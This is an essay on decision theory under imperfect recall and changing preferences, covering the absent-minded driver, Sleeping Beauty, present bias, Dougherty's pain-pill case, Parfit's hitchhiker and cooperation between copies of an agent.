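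The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p), the same as the probability that both men escape from their libraries. In both stories, the best result requires two different acts in response to the same observation, which no fixed rule can produce. Piccione and Rubinstein, following the mathematician John Isbell, prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only for someone who may face the same situation twice in one course of events. For anyone else, the expected payoff is linear in each probability, so setting that probability to either 0 or 1 is at least as good as any value in between.

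### The conflict at the junction

If the driver has no coin to toss, his best plan is always to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. His plan is worth only 1, so he wants to abandon it. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew that he would reach a junction, and his tastes haven't changed. His reasoning also undermines itself, because if he is the kind of driver who exits at junctions, he can't have passed one already, so this must be the first, and he should continue.

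Coins don't remove the conflict. Let α be the driver's probability of being at the first junction. If he can now choose a new p for this junction and any later one, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

because from the second junction he has only home and the motel ahead of him. This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/6α, provided that α is at least 3/7. A driver who follows the plan of 2/3 reaches the second junction on two journeys out of three, so over many journeys 3/5 of the junctions he meets are first junctions. With α = 3/5, his best choice becomes p = 1/3. He expects 9/5 from changing to it and only 8/5 from keeping to his plan.

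But a driver who always reasoned like this would do so at the first junction too, so he would make every journey with p = 1/3. That is worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he could have had. He would also reach the second junction less often than he assumed, so 3/5 would no longer be the right value for α. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that, with this reasoning, the driver's plan and beliefs are consistent only if he exits with probability 5/9. That plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19.

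The driver ranks the three journeys the same way at the bar and at both junctions. But valuing worlds consistently isn't enough to keep him to a plan. Whether he keeps to it also depends on how he combines those values with his beliefs about where he is.

### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but deny that they conflict. In their view, a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, but he knows that whatever reasoning convinces him will also convince him at the other junction.

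Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability q at the other junction. His probability of being at the first is then 1/(1 + q). Exiting now is worth 4 if he is at the second junction and 0 if he is at the first, so its expected value is 4q/(1 + q). If he continues, he gets 1 from the second junction and an average of 4 − 3q from the first, so the expected value of continuing is (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

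If the driver expects to continue at the other junction with probability 0.9, exiting is better, so he would exit there too and his expectation is wrong. If he expects to continue with probability 0.2, continuing is better, and his expectation is wrong again. The two options are equally good only when the probability is 2/3, where each has a value of 8/5. Only then does he have no reason to depart from what he expects to do, and this is also the plan he made at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein had developed the same test with help from Aumann, and they prove that the best plan always passes it.

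Other plans can also pass this test. In the library case where somebody has to send help, suppose Lingens expects the other man to follow his bookplate. If Lingens's own bookplate says Widener, the probability that somebody escapes is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 if he goes up and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 if he goes down. So he should follow his bookplate too, and neither man has a reason to change. But if each expected the other to go down regardless, both would go down, and one of them would be certain to escape. Aumann and his colleagues allow for this. They hold that the driver has to coordinate with himself before he sets out, because his poor memory prevents him from doing so on the road.

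Their answer also depends on the coins. Without coins, a driver who expects to continue at the other junction prefers to exit at this one, and a driver who expects to exit there prefers to continue here, so no choice passes the test. Aumann and his colleagues don't find this version very interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), think the paradox is strongest in this version, because being rational means choosing well from the options one has, and those may not include a biased coin.

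Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, also argues that a driver who is sure that q is 2/3 thinks every option is worth 8/5, so he has no reason to select the coin with a bias of 2/3 over any other. If he knows this about himself, it's hard to see how he could be sure that he selects that coin. The test shows that the plan is stable once he expects to follow it, but he needs some other reason to expect that. An obvious one is that he remembers the plan or can work it out again.

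Piccione and Rubinstein's main objection is that a driver who changes his mind need not assume that he does so at only one junction. He will face exactly the same circumstances at the next junction, so a decision to exit here seems to be evidence about what he would do there. They also describe a driver who consults a program at each junction and can then either accept its answer or replace the program with one that continues with probability p* from then on. This driver can settle what happens at a later junction. If the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that he is at the first junction, replacing the program with one that has p* = 1/3 again seems to raise his expectation from 8/5 to 9/5.

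Comparing policies shows that the driver does better to leave the program alone. If his policy is to replace it, he does so at the first junction, and his journeys are worth 1 on average, compared with 4/3 if he keeps it. The offer looks attractive only to a driver who assumes that he would have refused it at any earlier junction.

### Counting journeys or counting junctions

Even a driver who keeps to his plan seems to revise its value. He expects 4/3 at the bar but 8/5 at a junction, although he was certain to reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's observation that he would therefore consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the game while at the bar, but refuse the same offer on the road.

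The difference comes from what he averages over. If he uses the same p at both junctions and sets α to 1/(1 + p), his expectation at a junction becomes

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p).

The planned value, 4p − 3p², appears twice in the numerator because a journey that passes through both junctions is counted at each, though the driver receives its payoff only once. The denominator is the average number of junctions per journey. A driver who maximised this ratio would choose p ≈ 0.53 and expect about 1.67 at each junction, but his journeys would average only about 1.28. One commenter on *The Absent Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post about the paper by Aumann and his colleagues, describes this as maximising one's expectations instead of the value one can expect to produce.

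Lingens doesn't have this problem. Both libraries contain an amnesiac whatever the men do, so every world has the same number of places where he might be. If he gives each place a probability of 1/2 and assumes that the other man uses the same p, he expects both to escape with probability p(1 − p), the same answer he would have calculated from outside. The driver's choice, by contrast, affects how many junctions he reaches, and so how likely he is to be at each. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that Savage's theory requires the states an agent is uncertain about to be independent of its acts, and that "I am at the second junction" is not independent of the driver's acts.

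Schwarz would change the driver's beliefs, using an idea from the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, in which a coin toss decides whether a woman wakes once or twice, without remembering any earlier waking. *Thirders* give every possible waking the same probability, so the probability that the coin landed the way that wakes her once is 1/3. *Halfers* keep that probability at 1/2 and divide the other half between the two wakings. A halfer in the car keeps the original probability of each complete journey and divides it equally between the junctions on that journey. With p = 1/2, the probability of being at the first junction is then 3/4, compared with 2/3 for a thirder. If the driver also assumes that he will use the same coin at both junctions, his expectation on the road is 4p − 3p², and the conflict disappears.

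Piccione and Rubinstein had considered beliefs of this kind and found that people who hold them can lose money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller makes one stop or two, and the stops look alike. At each stop, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if there is only one stop and costs $1 if there are two. A halfer thinks the bet is worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and accepts it. But if there are two stops he accepts it twice, so he loses 45 cents per journey on average. He can avoid this loss by reasoning as Schwarz's driver does. If he assumes that accepting here means accepting at any other stop, he will see that a two-stop journey would cost him $2, and refuse.

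So beliefs about one's place can't be judged separately from assumptions about what one does elsewhere. For the driver, the four combinations lead to these probabilities of continuing:

| How he divides his belief | He treats his act at the other junction as fixed | He assumes it will match his act here |
|---|---|---|
| By how often he is at each junction | 2/3 | About 0.53 |
| By journey, then evenly between its junctions | About 0.74 | 2/3 |

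Two of the four combinations give the plan the driver made at the bar. Aumann and his colleagues defend one, and Schwarz defends the other. The right-hand column doesn't require one decision to cause the other. According to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, the driver's two decisions are correlated only because his memory is imperfect.

### Later work on imperfect recall

More recent work in game theory and computer science separates an agent's beliefs about where it is from its decision theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that an agent at a junction needs both. Its belief system gives the probability that it is at each place, and its decision theory specifies how its act there bears on its acts at places it can't tell apart from that one. The paper examines two ways of combining them under which the best plan is always an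 equilibrium, meaning that an agent who follows it has no reason to deviate. The two combinations coincide when the agent can't face the same situation twice on one path.

But finding the best plan can be very hard. The driver only has to maximise 4p − 3p², but a longer journey with more kinds of junction gives a more complicated polynomial. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that choosing the best policy under imperfect recall amounts to maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, and that any problem of maximising a polynomial over such probabilities can be turned into a decision under imperfect recall. The 2023 paper proves that even approximating the best plan faces a strong obstacle. So an agent might settle for a plan that it can't improve from any one place, because a better plan exists but is too hard to find.

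Another approach is to represent the policy explicitly. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes *forgetful* agents from *absent-minded* ones. A forgetful agent loses information between decisions but has a separate rule for each, while an absent-minded agent has a single rule for several decisions. In the diagrams, an arrow runs from this single rule to each decision it governs, so changing the rule changes all of those decisions. An updateless agent considers this effect when it chooses a policy.

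Some theorists think the driver's problem comes from a badly constructed model. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that two decisions on the same path should never share an information set, which is a set of situations the agent can't tell apart. He would replace the driver with two agents who don't know which of them will act first. If they behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The result is then 0 or 4, depending on who acts first, for an average of 2. The original driver can't achieve this average because he is a single agent. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) also works with models in which no path crosses an information set twice, a condition it calls the "Heraclitus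 property". But it doesn't treat the driver's story as contradictory, so excluding the story from a formal model doesn't show that nobody could be in his position.

### Does the driver need to ask where he is?

An updateless driver never has to answer this question. The LessWrong post represents his journey as a short program that calls his decision procedure at each junction. Without using α, the procedure averages the final payoffs for each way it could respond to the coin tosses and selects exiting one time in three.

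Some commenters on the post found this unsatisfying, because the driver surely has some degree of confidence that he is at the first junction. Another replied that "I'm at the first junction and not the second" isn't a proper event, since on some journeys he is at both, at different times. "I'm at one junction or the other" is true on every journey, so reaching a junction gives him no reason to change his probabilities. This is the same argument as the one about "It's Friday". It shows that the driver isn't asking which journey he is on, but Lewis could agree and still assign a probability to each pair of a journey and a junction. The updateless driver can choose a policy without those probabilities, but that doesn't show that they don't exist.

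*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes two ways an agent can evaluate a change in its act. From the *de se* perspective, named with Lewis's term for attitudes towards oneself, the agent measures what it would gain from its current situation onwards. From the *ex-ante* perspective, it measures the effect on the payoff expected before the game began. The paper recommends the ex-ante perspective for AI systems and teams, on the grounds that such agents should care about how their actions affect the overall result. It also gives two technical reasons. The de se perspective requires an agent to form beliefs about being in situations that its own plan rules out. It also uses fractions, like the driver's 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), whose denominators can shrink to zero in some games.

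The driver can take the de se perspective without caring about his place, because both perspectives can use the same payoffs for complete journeys. If he cares only about the value of the journey, he has a good reason to prefer the ex-ante perspective, which leads to better journeys on average. A Lingens who wants only his own escape doesn't have that reason. The value of his choice to him depends partly on the probability that he is at Stanford, and he can't replace that probability with an average over both men without changing what he wants.

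## Do an agent's moments need to rank worlds alike in order to plan together?

The absent-minded driver ranks journeys the same way all evening but still finds it hard to keep to a plan because he doesn't know where he is. An agent that always knows the time can have a similar difficulty if its ranking depends on the time. The coordination argument for the worlds-only view is based on this possibility. An agent makes choices at many moments, and each choice decides part of a single history. According to the argument, the agent should prefer the same history at every moment if those choices are to work together.

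On the worlds-only view, an agent's moments must rank worlds alike because they all use the same function U(w). The history that looks best on Monday still looks best on Tuesday, unless the agent learns something in between. On the centred view, the moments can share a function V(w,t) and still rank worlds differently, because the value of t changes from Monday to Tuesday. Alice's ranking changed in this way because each morning she wanted "today" off.

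### Ten now or fifteen later

Suppose an agent counts a reward in full if it comes now and at half its value if it comes later. The agent can have either 10 at time 1 or 15 at time 2. At time 0 both rewards are still to come, so they are worth 5 and 7.5, and the agent plans to wait for the 15. At time 1 the smaller reward is immediate and worth 10, while the larger is still worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. It has learned nothing in between, and V hasn't changed. Economists call this pattern *present bias*.

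The problem goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), where Strotz asked whether people who choose the best plan for the future will follow it if they are free to reconsider. He answered that they generally won't, even if everything turns out as they expected. He might give special weight to a glass of champagne on 26 September because the date is his birthday or because it is a certain distance away, and he pointed out that only the second reason can change as the date approaches.

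Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, calls preferences about whole worlds uncentred and preferences about a world together with one's place in it centred. His example of an uncentred preference is Garfield's, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, because he hates pain on Mondays. This preference is very odd, but "Garfield is in pain on a Monday" is an event, so the worlds-only view allows it. Garfield also has the same preference every day of the week, so his moments can plan together. The coordination argument therefore applies only to preferences about when events happen relative to the present, not to preferences about dates.

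Strotz thought that someone who foresees a reversal can do one of two things. They can *precommit*, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. The agent in the example would give up as much as 2.5 at time 0 to make sure of the 15. If they can't precommit, they can use *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. In the example, the only such plan is to take the 10.

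Precommitment satisfies the earlier moment's preference but frustrates the later one's, and the later moment would pay up to 2.5 to be released. A trader could profit from both moments. Suppose the agent starts with a claim to 10 at time 1. At time 0 it pays 1 to exchange this for 15 at time 2, and at time 1 it pays another 1 to change back. It now has its original claim but has lost 2, and both moments rank this history below the one in which it refused to trade. Podgorski describes a similar pair of trades. However, an agent that foresees the second trade can avoid the loss by refusing the first.

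### Discounting at a constant rate

A ranking can depend on the time without reversing. Under *exponential discounting*, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor k, which is between 0 and 1:

V(w,t) = r(t) + k · r(t+1) + k² · r(t+2) + …,

where r(s) is the reward at time s in world w. If k is 0.8, the agent values the two rewards at 8 and 9.6 at time 0 and at 10 and 12 at time 1, so it waits for the 15 as planned. If k is 0.5, the values are 5 and 3.75 at time 0 and 10 and 7.5 at time 1, so it plans to take the 10 and does. Moving one step closer divides the value of every future reward by k, which can't change their order.

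Strotz proved that, if the weight of a reward depends only on how far in the future it is, discounting at a constant rate is the only kind of discounting under which people always confirm their earlier plans. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

An exponential discounter still violates the worlds-only view. If the discount factor k is 0.8 per time step, the same history, with 15 at time 2, is worth 9.6 at time 0 and 12 at time 1.

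Reversals can come from caring about one's future as well as from neglecting it. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that forward-looking people should take account of their overall well-being in later periods, which includes how they will then feel about their own future, and that anyone who does this is bound to be time-inconsistent.

This can happen, for example, when an agent's well-being at each moment is its present reward plus half of its well-being at the next moment, a quarter of its well-being at the one after, then an eighth, and so on. A reward at the next moment counts for half its value. A reward two steps away counts for a quarter directly, and for another quarter because it adds half its value to the next moment's well-being, half of which the agent counts now. For a reward three steps away, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4, which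 is again a half. Every future reward counts for half its value, as it does for the agent who couldn't wait for the 15.

### How much agreement a plan requires

The coordination argument supports a condition on each pair of moments t and t′. For any two histories w and w′ that both moments could still help to bring about,

V(w,t) > V(w′,t) if and only if V(w,t′) > V(w′,t′).

Moments that meet this condition may disagree about how good a history is, as long as they put histories in the same order. If their choices involve risk, they should also agree about gambles. That requires

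V(w,t) = a(t) · U(w) + b(t), where a(t) is always positive.

The terms a(t) and b(t) only change the unit and the zero of the scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves arbitrary. Exponential discounting fits this form for histories that share a past, with a(t) growing by a factor of 1/k at each step. The worlds-only view also requires a(t) and b(t) to stay constant, so an agent's moments can plan together without satisfying it.

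Defenders of that view can still point out that U alone is enough to predict every choice such an agent makes when it knows the time, much as an ordinary ranking of worlds was enough for Alice when she knew she was Alice.

Uncertainty about the time can make an agent who discounts later rewards at a constant rate change his plans. Suppose each day of delay halves the value of a reward, and a coin toss on Sunday night decides whether a man wakes on Monday (heads) or sleeps through to Tuesday (tails). He can bet on heads for a reward of 10 or on tails for a reward of 6, and either bet pays out on Wednesday. On Sunday, both payments are three days away, so he prefers to bet on heads. When he wakes, he doesn't know what day it is, and heads and tails are still equally likely. If it is Monday, 10 on Wednesday is worth 2.5, and if it is Tuesday, 6 on Wednesday is worth 3. The bet on heads then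 has an expected value of 1.25 and the bet on tails 1.5, so he wants to switch to tails.

He prefers 10 on Wednesday to 6 on Wednesday whichever day it is, and he considers tails no more likely than he did on Sunday. He changes his mind because a(t) is larger on Tuesday than on Monday, which makes him care more about the world in which he wakes later. So for agents who may lose track of time, the argument also rules out changes in a(t). It still allows b(t) to vary, as b(t) does when someone idly wishes it were Friday.

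A single plan may require less agreement than this. If the present-biased agent's second reward were 25 instead of 15, it would be worth 12.5 at both times, which is more than the 10. The agent would wait as planned, even though its moments would still rank other pairs of rewards differently. To carry out a plan without binding itself, an agent only has to prefer continuing at each point where it could stop.

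### The patient and the two pills

Lewis, sitting by the fire, is glad that his unpleasant work is over, much as Prior was glad that something was over. He has nothing left to decide, so his preference for the work to be past seemed unable to guide a choice. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that such preferences can guide choices, with bad results.

A patient enters hospital on Monday and learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, with equal probability. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course is three painful hours on Thursday. She will have amnesia for several days after any operation, but she can read the date from a calendar by her bed. On Monday she hopes for the late course, because it has two fewer hours of pain. If she is future-biased, then on Wednesday she will hope that she is on the early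 course, because she would have only one hour of pain left instead of three.

She is also averse to risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average in return for a smaller gap between the better outcome and the worse one. Dougherty supposes that she will accept one extra minute to narrow the gap by an hour. On Monday she can take a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the early course and lengthens it by 31 on the late course. On Wednesday she can take another, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 on the late course. In minutes of pain still to come, she faces these choices:

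| Choice | Early course | Late course | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: refuse the first pill | 300 | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| Monday: take it | 271 | 211 | 241 | 60 |
| Wednesday, after the first pill: refuse the second | 31 | 211 | 121 | 180 |
| Wednesday, after the first pill: take it | 61 | 181 | 121 | 120 |

She takes both. Whichever course she is on, she has one more minute of pain on Thursday than if she had refused both, with no benefit in return.

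Looking ahead protected the present-biased agent from the trader, but it doesn't protect this patient. Suppose she knows on Monday that she will take the second pill. If she refuses the first, she faces 330 minutes on the early course or 150 on the late one. If she takes it, she faces 301 or 181. The first pill again narrows the gap by an hour and adds only one minute on average, so she takes it. On Wednesday, she would want the second pill even if she had refused the first. On both days she would rather take neither pill than both, but she can't make that choice on either day. Dougherty notes that her rankings on the two days have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

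One reply is that the patient loses because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. If she could decide on Monday what to do on Wednesday, she would avoid the loss. Dougherty cites Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argue the same about people who lose out in certain puzzles about infinity. He answers that this reply would also excuse someone with cyclic preferences, who could avoid a money pump by binding herself.

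Another reply is that people may change their minds. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, describe a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to be a tax accountant, and ask which of a changing person's preferences should guide a choice. Dougherty sees nothing irrational in being liberal in youth and conservative in middle age. But someone who changes in this way no longer endorses the earlier view, whereas the patient thinks on both days that it is appropriate to want pain behind her. He admits that if her moments were different agents, their failure to harmonise would be no defect in any of them. He finds that view of persons implausible, and tentatively concludes that preferring pain to be past is irrational.

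This conclusion follows only if future bias is the part of the combination at fault. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, a 2023 reply, argues that only the combination may be irrational, just as each preference in a cycle can be reasonable by itself. Dougherty considered this answer but thought it would look ad hoc without an explanation of what is wrong with combining these two preferences. According to the reply, his own story provides that explanation, which is no harder to grasp than a money pump.

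Risk aversion about pain is also questionable. It makes sense to pay for insurance if each further dollar lost does more damage than the last, but in the hospital story every minute hurts as much as any other. The reply takes this objection from Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan. A future-biased patient who simply minimised her average pain would lose nothing, because she would refuse the first pill, which raises the average from 240 minutes to 241.

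Greene and Sullivan still think future bias is the problem, because it also causes trouble when combined with a wish to avoid regret. In the reply's version of their argument, two dogs have to take turns with a bone. A future-biased dog knows that if it goes first, it will later wish it had gone second, so it accepts a slightly smaller bone to go second. If future bias is irrational, that explains both problems. But it is at least as natural to question the wish to avoid regret, since the dog gives up part of its bone to satisfy that wish.

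The reply also reports an experiment with 75 philosophy students who had passed comprehension questions about a version of the hospital story. The researchers expected most of them to choose both pills, but 37 chose the first, 34 chose the second and only 19 chose both. Choosing one pill had no detectable association with choosing the other, so the students didn't seem to be avoiding the combination. A quarter of them would have had the extra minute of pain, though the case was complicated and imaginary.

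Dougherty's later *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* gives an argument that doesn't depend on risk. It holds that rationality requires an exchange rate between pleasures or pains and goods of other kinds. A future-biased person will have trouble keeping that rate fixed, because the same pain matters less to them once it is over. Someone who thinks that past pain really does matter less can ask why the rate should stay fixed.

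The hospital story matters to the dispute about worlds and centres even if the patient is rational, because it shows that a preference for pain to be past can affect choices. On Wednesday she can't change whether Tuesday's operation took place, but she doesn't know whether it did, so her attitude to it affects which pill she wants.

### A chain of four moments

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an aim tied to a time can defeat itself in the same way as an aim tied to a person. If an agent at each moment successfully pursues the aim it has then, each of those aims may be less fully achieved than if the agent had never done so. The patient's two pills are an example.

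But moments with different aims can also miss a gain without defeating themselves in this way. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest allocates the income from an estate each year, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. Suppose there are four moments in such a line, and each can pay 2 to give the next one 3. The fourth has nobody to pay. If the other three all pay, the results are

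−2, +1, +1 and +3.

The total rises by 3. But if each moment cares only about its own result, none of them will pay, because a payment costs 2 and nothing comes back. The second moment keeps what it receives from the first whether or not it passes anything on.

The first moment does better if nobody pays, so it would not agree to the plan, and it would be wrong to call these aims self-defeating. Excusing the first moment from paying would make the results 0, −2, +1 and +3, and the second moment would then have the same complaint. A longer chain has a larger total, but some moment still has to pay first. In a group of people, the others could compensate whoever went first, but a later moment can't send anything back to an earlier one.

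Now suppose the moments are present-biased, so each counts its own result in full and every later result at half. The first moment values the full chain at −2 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 3) = 0.5, so it prefers everyone paying to nobody paying, as do the other moments. But a moment that pays loses 2 and gives the next one 3, which it counts as only 1.5. Each moment would like the others to pay but would rather not pay itself, so nobody does. This is a case of Parfit's kind, since all four moments prefer the outcome they fail to reach.

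The moments secure the gain of 3 when each cares enough about the next. If every moment ranks histories by the total, each payment is worth making, and the moments willingly make all three. But the worlds-only view doesn't guarantee this, because the moments would also share a function U if all four cared only about the first moment's result, and then the first would keep its 2. Exponential discounters with k = 0.8 would pay even though their preferences are centred, because 0.8 × 3 is 2.4, which is more than 2.

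Parfit and some later philosophers suggest that it is rational to care less about a future self with whom one shares fewer memories, beliefs and values. Podgorski tests this with a story about Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and has to take a pill that will change his personality and suppress his memories for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If it is rational to care less about a weakly connected future self, Jekyll has some reason to leave the longer operation to that self. Podgorski thinks it fairly clear that he should choose the shorter one. If so, a weak connection between two moments is a poor reason for the earlier one to ignore the later one's pain.

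### Keeping a plan for the sake of one's past self

An agent can fail to carry out a plan even if all its moments rank worlds alike. In the story of Parfit's hitchhiker, somebody is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting behaviour will take them to the city only if he expects them to pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and nothing can force them to pay once they are there. The hitchhiker prefers a free rescue to a paid one, and a paid one to death. They keep this ranking in the city, where they can get the outcome they like best by walking away without paying. But if the driver predicts that they will do this, he won't give them the ride.

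On one proposal, the hitchhiker's reason to pay comes from a theory of commitment that is separate from decision theory. Decision theory determines which act is best now, and in the city that is keeping the money. Under the theory of commitment, the hitchhiker should act as they would earlier have bound themselves to act, out of something like loyalty to their past self. An agent that adopts this principle will generally choose as an updateless agent would, but doesn't have to claim that each of these choices is rational by itself.

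If the proposal works, moments that are loyal enough to a plan don't need to rank worlds alike to carry it out. The present-biased agent would rather have the 10 at time 1, but it can wait for the 15 at time 2 because that was the plan. The same loyalty makes the hitchhiker pay. So a common ranking isn't sufficient for carrying out a plan.

It is less clear that this counts as cooperation. On Monday, Dougherty's patient would most like to take the first pill and bind herself to refuse the second. If she is loyal on Wednesday, she refuses it and avoids the certain loss of a minute. But of the four possible combinations of pills, this is the one she likes least on Wednesday, so only the earlier moment gets what it wants. In the chain, a first moment that cares only about itself has no reason to give anything up, even if later moments are loyal to it, so the gain of 3 is still lost. Loyalty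 would help there only if someone who cared about all four moments had made a plan earlier.

Loyalty can also require great sacrifice. Suppose a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases offers a choice between two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box means hours of cleaning up glitter. The left-hand box holds a bomb if the predictor expected the person to take the right-hand one, and is otherwise empty. Someone who would accept a minute chance of death to avoid the cleaning would commit in advance to taking the left-hand box. If they then see a bomb there, loyalty to that commitment requires them to take the box and die. Critics of updateless decision theory consider this a decisive objection to calling that choice rational. The commitment proposal doesn't use the word "rational", but it still needs an explanation of why a person looking at the bomb should care what they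 would once have promised.

Parfit doubted that earlier preferences carry this kind of authority. According to *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, he argued that his younger self's preference for writing romantic poetry over gardening gave him no reason at all to prefer it later. A defender of loyalty can answer that the hitchhiker, unlike Parfit, owes a debt, because the rescue depended on how they would act in the city. That answer works for the hitchhiker but not for the agent at time 1, who has received nothing in return for waiting and can only appeal to its earlier preference for the 15.

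## Do copies of an agent need to rank worlds alike in order to cooperate?

Several copies of an agent can exist at once and affect one another. According to the coordination argument, copies need a common ranking of worlds, as an agent's successive moments do, because their separate choices together produce one world. But copies in exactly the same state of mind have an advantage that successive moments usually lack, because they will probably make the same choice and each can know this.

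### Two copies who can both pay

Suppose a machine makes two copies of an agent and puts them in identical rooms. Each copy can give up 2 so that the other gets 3, and they choose at the same time.

| | Copy 2 pays | Copy 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 pays | 1 each | −2 for copy 1, 3 for copy 2 |
| Copy 1 refuses | 3 for copy 1, −2 for copy 2 | 0 each |

If the copies rank worlds by the total, both will pay, since each payment raises the total by 1 whatever the other copy does.

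Copies that value only their own payoffs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a copy treats the other's choice as fixed, paying costs it 2 and gains it nothing. Both therefore refuse and get 0, though both would prefer the 1 they would get if both paid. Causal decision theorists recommend refusing, because neither choice causes the other. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs that act. A copy that is sure the other will choose as it does expects 1 if it pays and 0 if it refuses, so it pays.

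The link between the choices doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the copies choose alike with probability m, whichever act this copy performs. Then paying is worth 3m − 2 and refusing is worth 3(1 − m), so paying is better when m is above 5/6.

So selfish copies can cooperate even though they would rank the two worlds where only one of them pays in opposite orders. A perfect link between their choices rules those worlds out, and both copies prefer the world where both pay to the world where neither does. They therefore agree about every world they could still bring about, which is all that the argument about moments required, and their preferences are still centred. But their cooperation depends on the link, whereas copies that value the total would pay without it, even if they expected the other copy to refuse.

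### When only one copy can pay

Now suppose that only copy 1 can pay, and that each copy learns its number before copy 1 decides. If copy 1 is selfish, it compares −2 with 0 and refuses. A link can't help, because copy 2 has no choice to make.

Before the copies learned their numbers, each would have welcomed the policy "pay if you are copy 1". Each had an even chance of being either copy, so the policy was worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to each. Copy 1 now knows that it is the copy that loses 2.

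If copy 1 pays anyway, as an updateless agent would, it acts as if it ranked worlds by the two copies' average payoff. A selfish agent that keeps to its best early policy therefore behaves like an impartial one. This seems to favour the worlds-only view, but, as with the patients in the hospital, the resemblance depends on the agent having an even chance of being either copy. A selfish copy that gives probability p to being copy 1 values the policy at −2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 5p, so it would reject the policy if p were above 3/5, whereas a copy that values the total would pay for any p.

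As in the chain of four moments, copies that care only somewhat more about themselves than about each other can still cooperate. Suppose copy 1 can pay 2 to give copy 2 a gain of 3, and each counts the other's payoff at 0.8 of its own. Copy 1 then values the payment at 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4 and copy 2 values it at 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, so both want copy 1 to pay. They would disagree if copy 2 gained only 2, because copy 1 would then value the payment at −0.4 and copy 2 at 0.4.

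### Adopting common preferences

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, questioned in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* whether the axiom applies to uncertainty about one's place. In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine, so you press C.

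Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If both copies press A, there is a 1/2 chance that neither is protected, whereas if both press C, one of them certainly is. As with the two patients' gloves, this difference matters only to someone who cares about the combination of outcomes. Every button gives a selfish copy a 1/2 chance of being protected, and the expected number of people protected is 1 in each case.

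In the discussion that followed, Dai considered two agents that know each other's source code. Each could replace its preferences with a compromise between the two sets, expecting the other to do the same. Dai suggested that this would amount to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. In the payment game, each copy would start caring about the total instead of only about itself. Dai then asked whether the same reasoning would lead all sufficiently reflective agents, even in different possible worlds, to adopt one set of preferences.

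This suggestion partly reverses the coordination argument. If selfish agents can cooperate by adopting a common ranking, the ranking results from their cooperation, and they didn't need it beforehand.

Another participant replied that the agents needn't change their preferences at all. The same system can be described as three cooperating agents, as two agents (one of them a merger of two), or as a single merged agent. For this participant, the important condition was that the arrangement be a *Pareto improvement* on anything a smaller group could arrange, meaning better for somebody and worse for nobody.

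Dai saw a similarity to the *core* in cooperative game theory, which is the set of agreements that no group of players could improve on by leaving to make its own. In the game where both copies can pay, mutual payment is in the core because a copy that left could count on only 0. When only copy 1 can pay and it knows its number, an agreement that it should pay isn't in the core, since copy 1 would do better alone. The same agreement would be in the core if the copies made it beforehand, when it was worth 0.5 to each. But this part of game theory assumes that players keep their agreements, so it doesn't explain why copy 1 should keep this one.

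The participant who denied that agents need to merge also argued that agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose history forks, with equal probability, into a world with agent A or a world with agent B. Each agent can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 2 units of what the other values. Before the fork, by either agent's standard, the expected value is 0.5 if each plans to produce what it values itself and 1 if each plans to produce what the other values.

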